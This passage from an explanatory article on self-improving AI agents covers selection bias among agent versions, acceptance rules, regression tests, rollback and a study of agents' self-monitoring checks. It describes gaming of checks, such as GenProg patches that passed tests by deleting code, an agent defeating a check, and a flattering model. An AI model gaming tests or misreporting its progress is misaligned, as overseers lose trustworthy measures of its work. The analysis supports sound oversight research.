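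Self-extending software gains new functions while in use. In April 2026, researchers presented SelfEvolve at SEAMS, a conference on self-adaptive systems. In this architecture, agents generate code at run time to add functions. SEAMS's *Accepted Papers* (2026) lists it as a short paper, a category for new ideas and ongoing research without a mature evaluation. SelfEvolve therefore suggests where research is heading, but it is not yet evidence that self-extension is reliable.

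A system that extends itself with new code is harder to verify than one that chooses among prepared options. Suppose the online shop's loop could write code and responded to a rush of visitors by adding a waiting-room page. No tester could have examined that page before release. The 300-millisecond target also doesn't cover who should leave the waiting room first, so a monitor would have no requirement to check that order against. A person or another program would have to write a new requirement along with the new function.

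### Why the best of eighty versions looks too good

A system that makes many versions of itself and keeps the best scorer also tends to overestimate its progress. As an invented example, suppose it makes 80 versions and tests each on 60 tasks, as many as in the early tests on SWE-bench. None of the changes has any effect, and every version has a 50% chance of solving each task. Luck alone then spreads the scores with a standard deviation of

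√(0.5 × 0.5/60) ≈ 6.5 percentage points

The highest of 80 such scores is, on average, about 2.4 standard deviations above the true value. The best-scoring version therefore solves about 39 of the 60 tasks, or 65%, which is 15 points too high. A developer who looked only at that version's score would report a large improvement when there was none.

The error is usually smaller in practice because versions of the same agent tend to fail the same hard tasks, so luck has less effect on which one scores best. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run, nearly half the new agents also failed the basic editing test and were excluded from selection. Even so, the best Polyglot agent scored 38% on the 50 tasks that had guided the search and 30.7% on the full benchmark. The original agent scored about 14% on both, so the 50 tasks were not easier in general. Zhang and colleagues rightly use the lower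 figure in their summary.

### Ways to accept a change, and what they miss

The simplest remedy is to test the winner again on fresh tasks, which in the example brings its expected score back to 50%. None of these tasks can come from the earlier test. On SWE-bench, the larger test of 200 tasks included the first 60, so a lucky winner with 39 successes on those 60 and 70 on the other 140 would score 109/200, or 54.5%, which is still 4.5 points too high. Fresh tasks also become part of the selection once their results decide which version survives. If they measure only coding, they will not reveal that an agent has started to accept malicious requests.

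A statistical acceptance rule sets a pass mark that a version would rarely reach by luck. A single version with a 50% chance of solving each task has a 4.6% chance of solving at least 37 of 60, so 37 would be the pass mark for a 5% risk of error. But the risk grows with the number of tests, as it does for updates to medical software, and with 80 such versions the chance that at least one passes is about 98%. Dividing the 5% risk equally among them raises the pass mark to 43, but a version that has really improved to 60% would then pass only about 4% of the time. The developer would need about 410 tasks per version to accept it four times out of five. More tasks would not catch an agent that has defeated a check, because its higher score is not due to luck. A rule that tolerates small losses can also let them add up over many updates.

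Regression tests check that functions which used to work still do. The Darwin Gödel Machine applies a minimal one when it discards agents that can no longer edit code. Such tests protect only what they cover. GenProg, a program that searches for patches that pass a set of tests, had reportedly fixed 55 of 105 faults in real software, but Qi and colleagues found that only two of the 55 had a correct patch. Some of the tests checked only that the program ended without an error code, not that its output was right. Of the 110 GenProg patches that gave the right output for every test, 104 amounted to deleting a function or part of one. Some patches also created new security holes. When Qi and colleagues improved the tests and ran GenProg again on the faults it had patched wrongly, it found no patches.

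Rollback, returning to an earlier version, limits how long a bad change can do harm. It can't undo harm already done, as with OpenAI's flattering model, and it doesn't help if the environment has changed so that the old version fails too. It also requires detecting that the new version has gone wrong.

### Failures that agents could repair but do not notice

*Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) measured how often self-improving agents notice their failures. The agents wrote programs, ran them, studied the mistakes and revised the code over several rounds. The finished program then ran without the agent, and only an alarm from the program's runtime checks could call the agent back. The agent had been told to write these checks for everything the program's rules relied on.

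Cao and colleagues then changed something in the program's environment, such as how an object moved or what a reply from another service meant, and confirmed that the task was still possible. They counted a program as failed if it kept less than half of its original score. For each failure, they recorded whether the checks raised an alarm. They also called the agent back in every case, without telling it what had changed, to see whether it could repair the program.

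The tasks were playing two arcade games (Seaquest and Kangaroo) and a survival game (Craftax), adding and removing servers for a simulated service much as the online shop's loop does, and compiling a daily report from several applications (AppWorld). The main results come from OpenAI's Codex. The table compares its checks with a one-line rule that raises an alarm when the program's successes fall below half their usual number.

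| Task | Failures missed by the program's own checks | Failures missed by the one-line rule |
|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 52% | 7% |
| Kangaroo | 55% | 9% |
| Servers | 64% | 8% |
| AppWorld | 89% | not possible |
| Craftax | 0% | 25% |

The rule cannot work in AppWorld because the program has no way to check whether its report is correct. The perfect result in Craftax is based on only eight failures.

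Codex could repair most of the failures for which its programs raised no alarm: 69 of 77 in Seaquest, all 37 in the server task and all 55 in AppWorld. These counts include failures of programs written without checks. Two weaker models rarely repaired a failure in the server task, so an earlier alarm would have helped them little.

One Seaquest program shows how a correct check can miss a failure. The player steers a submarine that rescues divers, and the program checked that touching a diver added one to the number on board. When Cao and colleagues made the divers swim away, the submarine never touched one again, so the check had nothing to test. The program did not check whether rescues were still happening, so it raised no alarm when they fell from 3.6 per game to none.

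This is partly due to the instructions. Outside AppWorld, the agent was not told that the program would be deployed or that an alarm would call it back. When Cao and colleagues added a paragraph saying that only a broken check could call the agent back, the share of failures that new Codex programs missed fell from 69% to 6% in Seaquest and from 95% to 0% in AppWorld. All the new Seaquest programs checked that rescues continued. The researchers report that they had wrongly predicted, in writing, that most failures in AppWorld would still go unnoticed. However, three open models still missed 84% to 100% of failures in AppWorld even with the added paragraph.

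They also replayed ten-day deployments of failing programs in which the environment changed before the fourth day. In Seaquest, an unrepaired program achieved 35% of its normal total. It achieved 46% when its own checks triggered the call to Codex, and 86% when Codex was called on the day of the change. Replacing Codex with a hypothetical perfect repairer, while keeping the program's own checks, added only one percentage point, so for a capable agent, better detection helped far more than better repair.

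An alarm that reacts to every change also has a drawback, which is that it raises many false alarms. A general monitor, which learned the normal ranges of many measurements from 20 ordinary runs, missed only 5% of the Seaquest failures, but it raised alarms for 69% of the programs that still worked after a change. That false-alarm rate is acceptable only where calling the agent takes few resources.

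Five of the 25 changes caused 187 of the 295 Seaquest failures, and when Cao and colleagues allowed for this concentration, only the AppWorld result was clearly above one half. The agents revised separate programs rather than their own code, so the study does not directly measure systems like the Darwin Gödel Machine. But both kinds of system select versions by task performance, so a version gains no advantage by reporting its own failures. Cao and colleagues did not test a system that also selects for detection.
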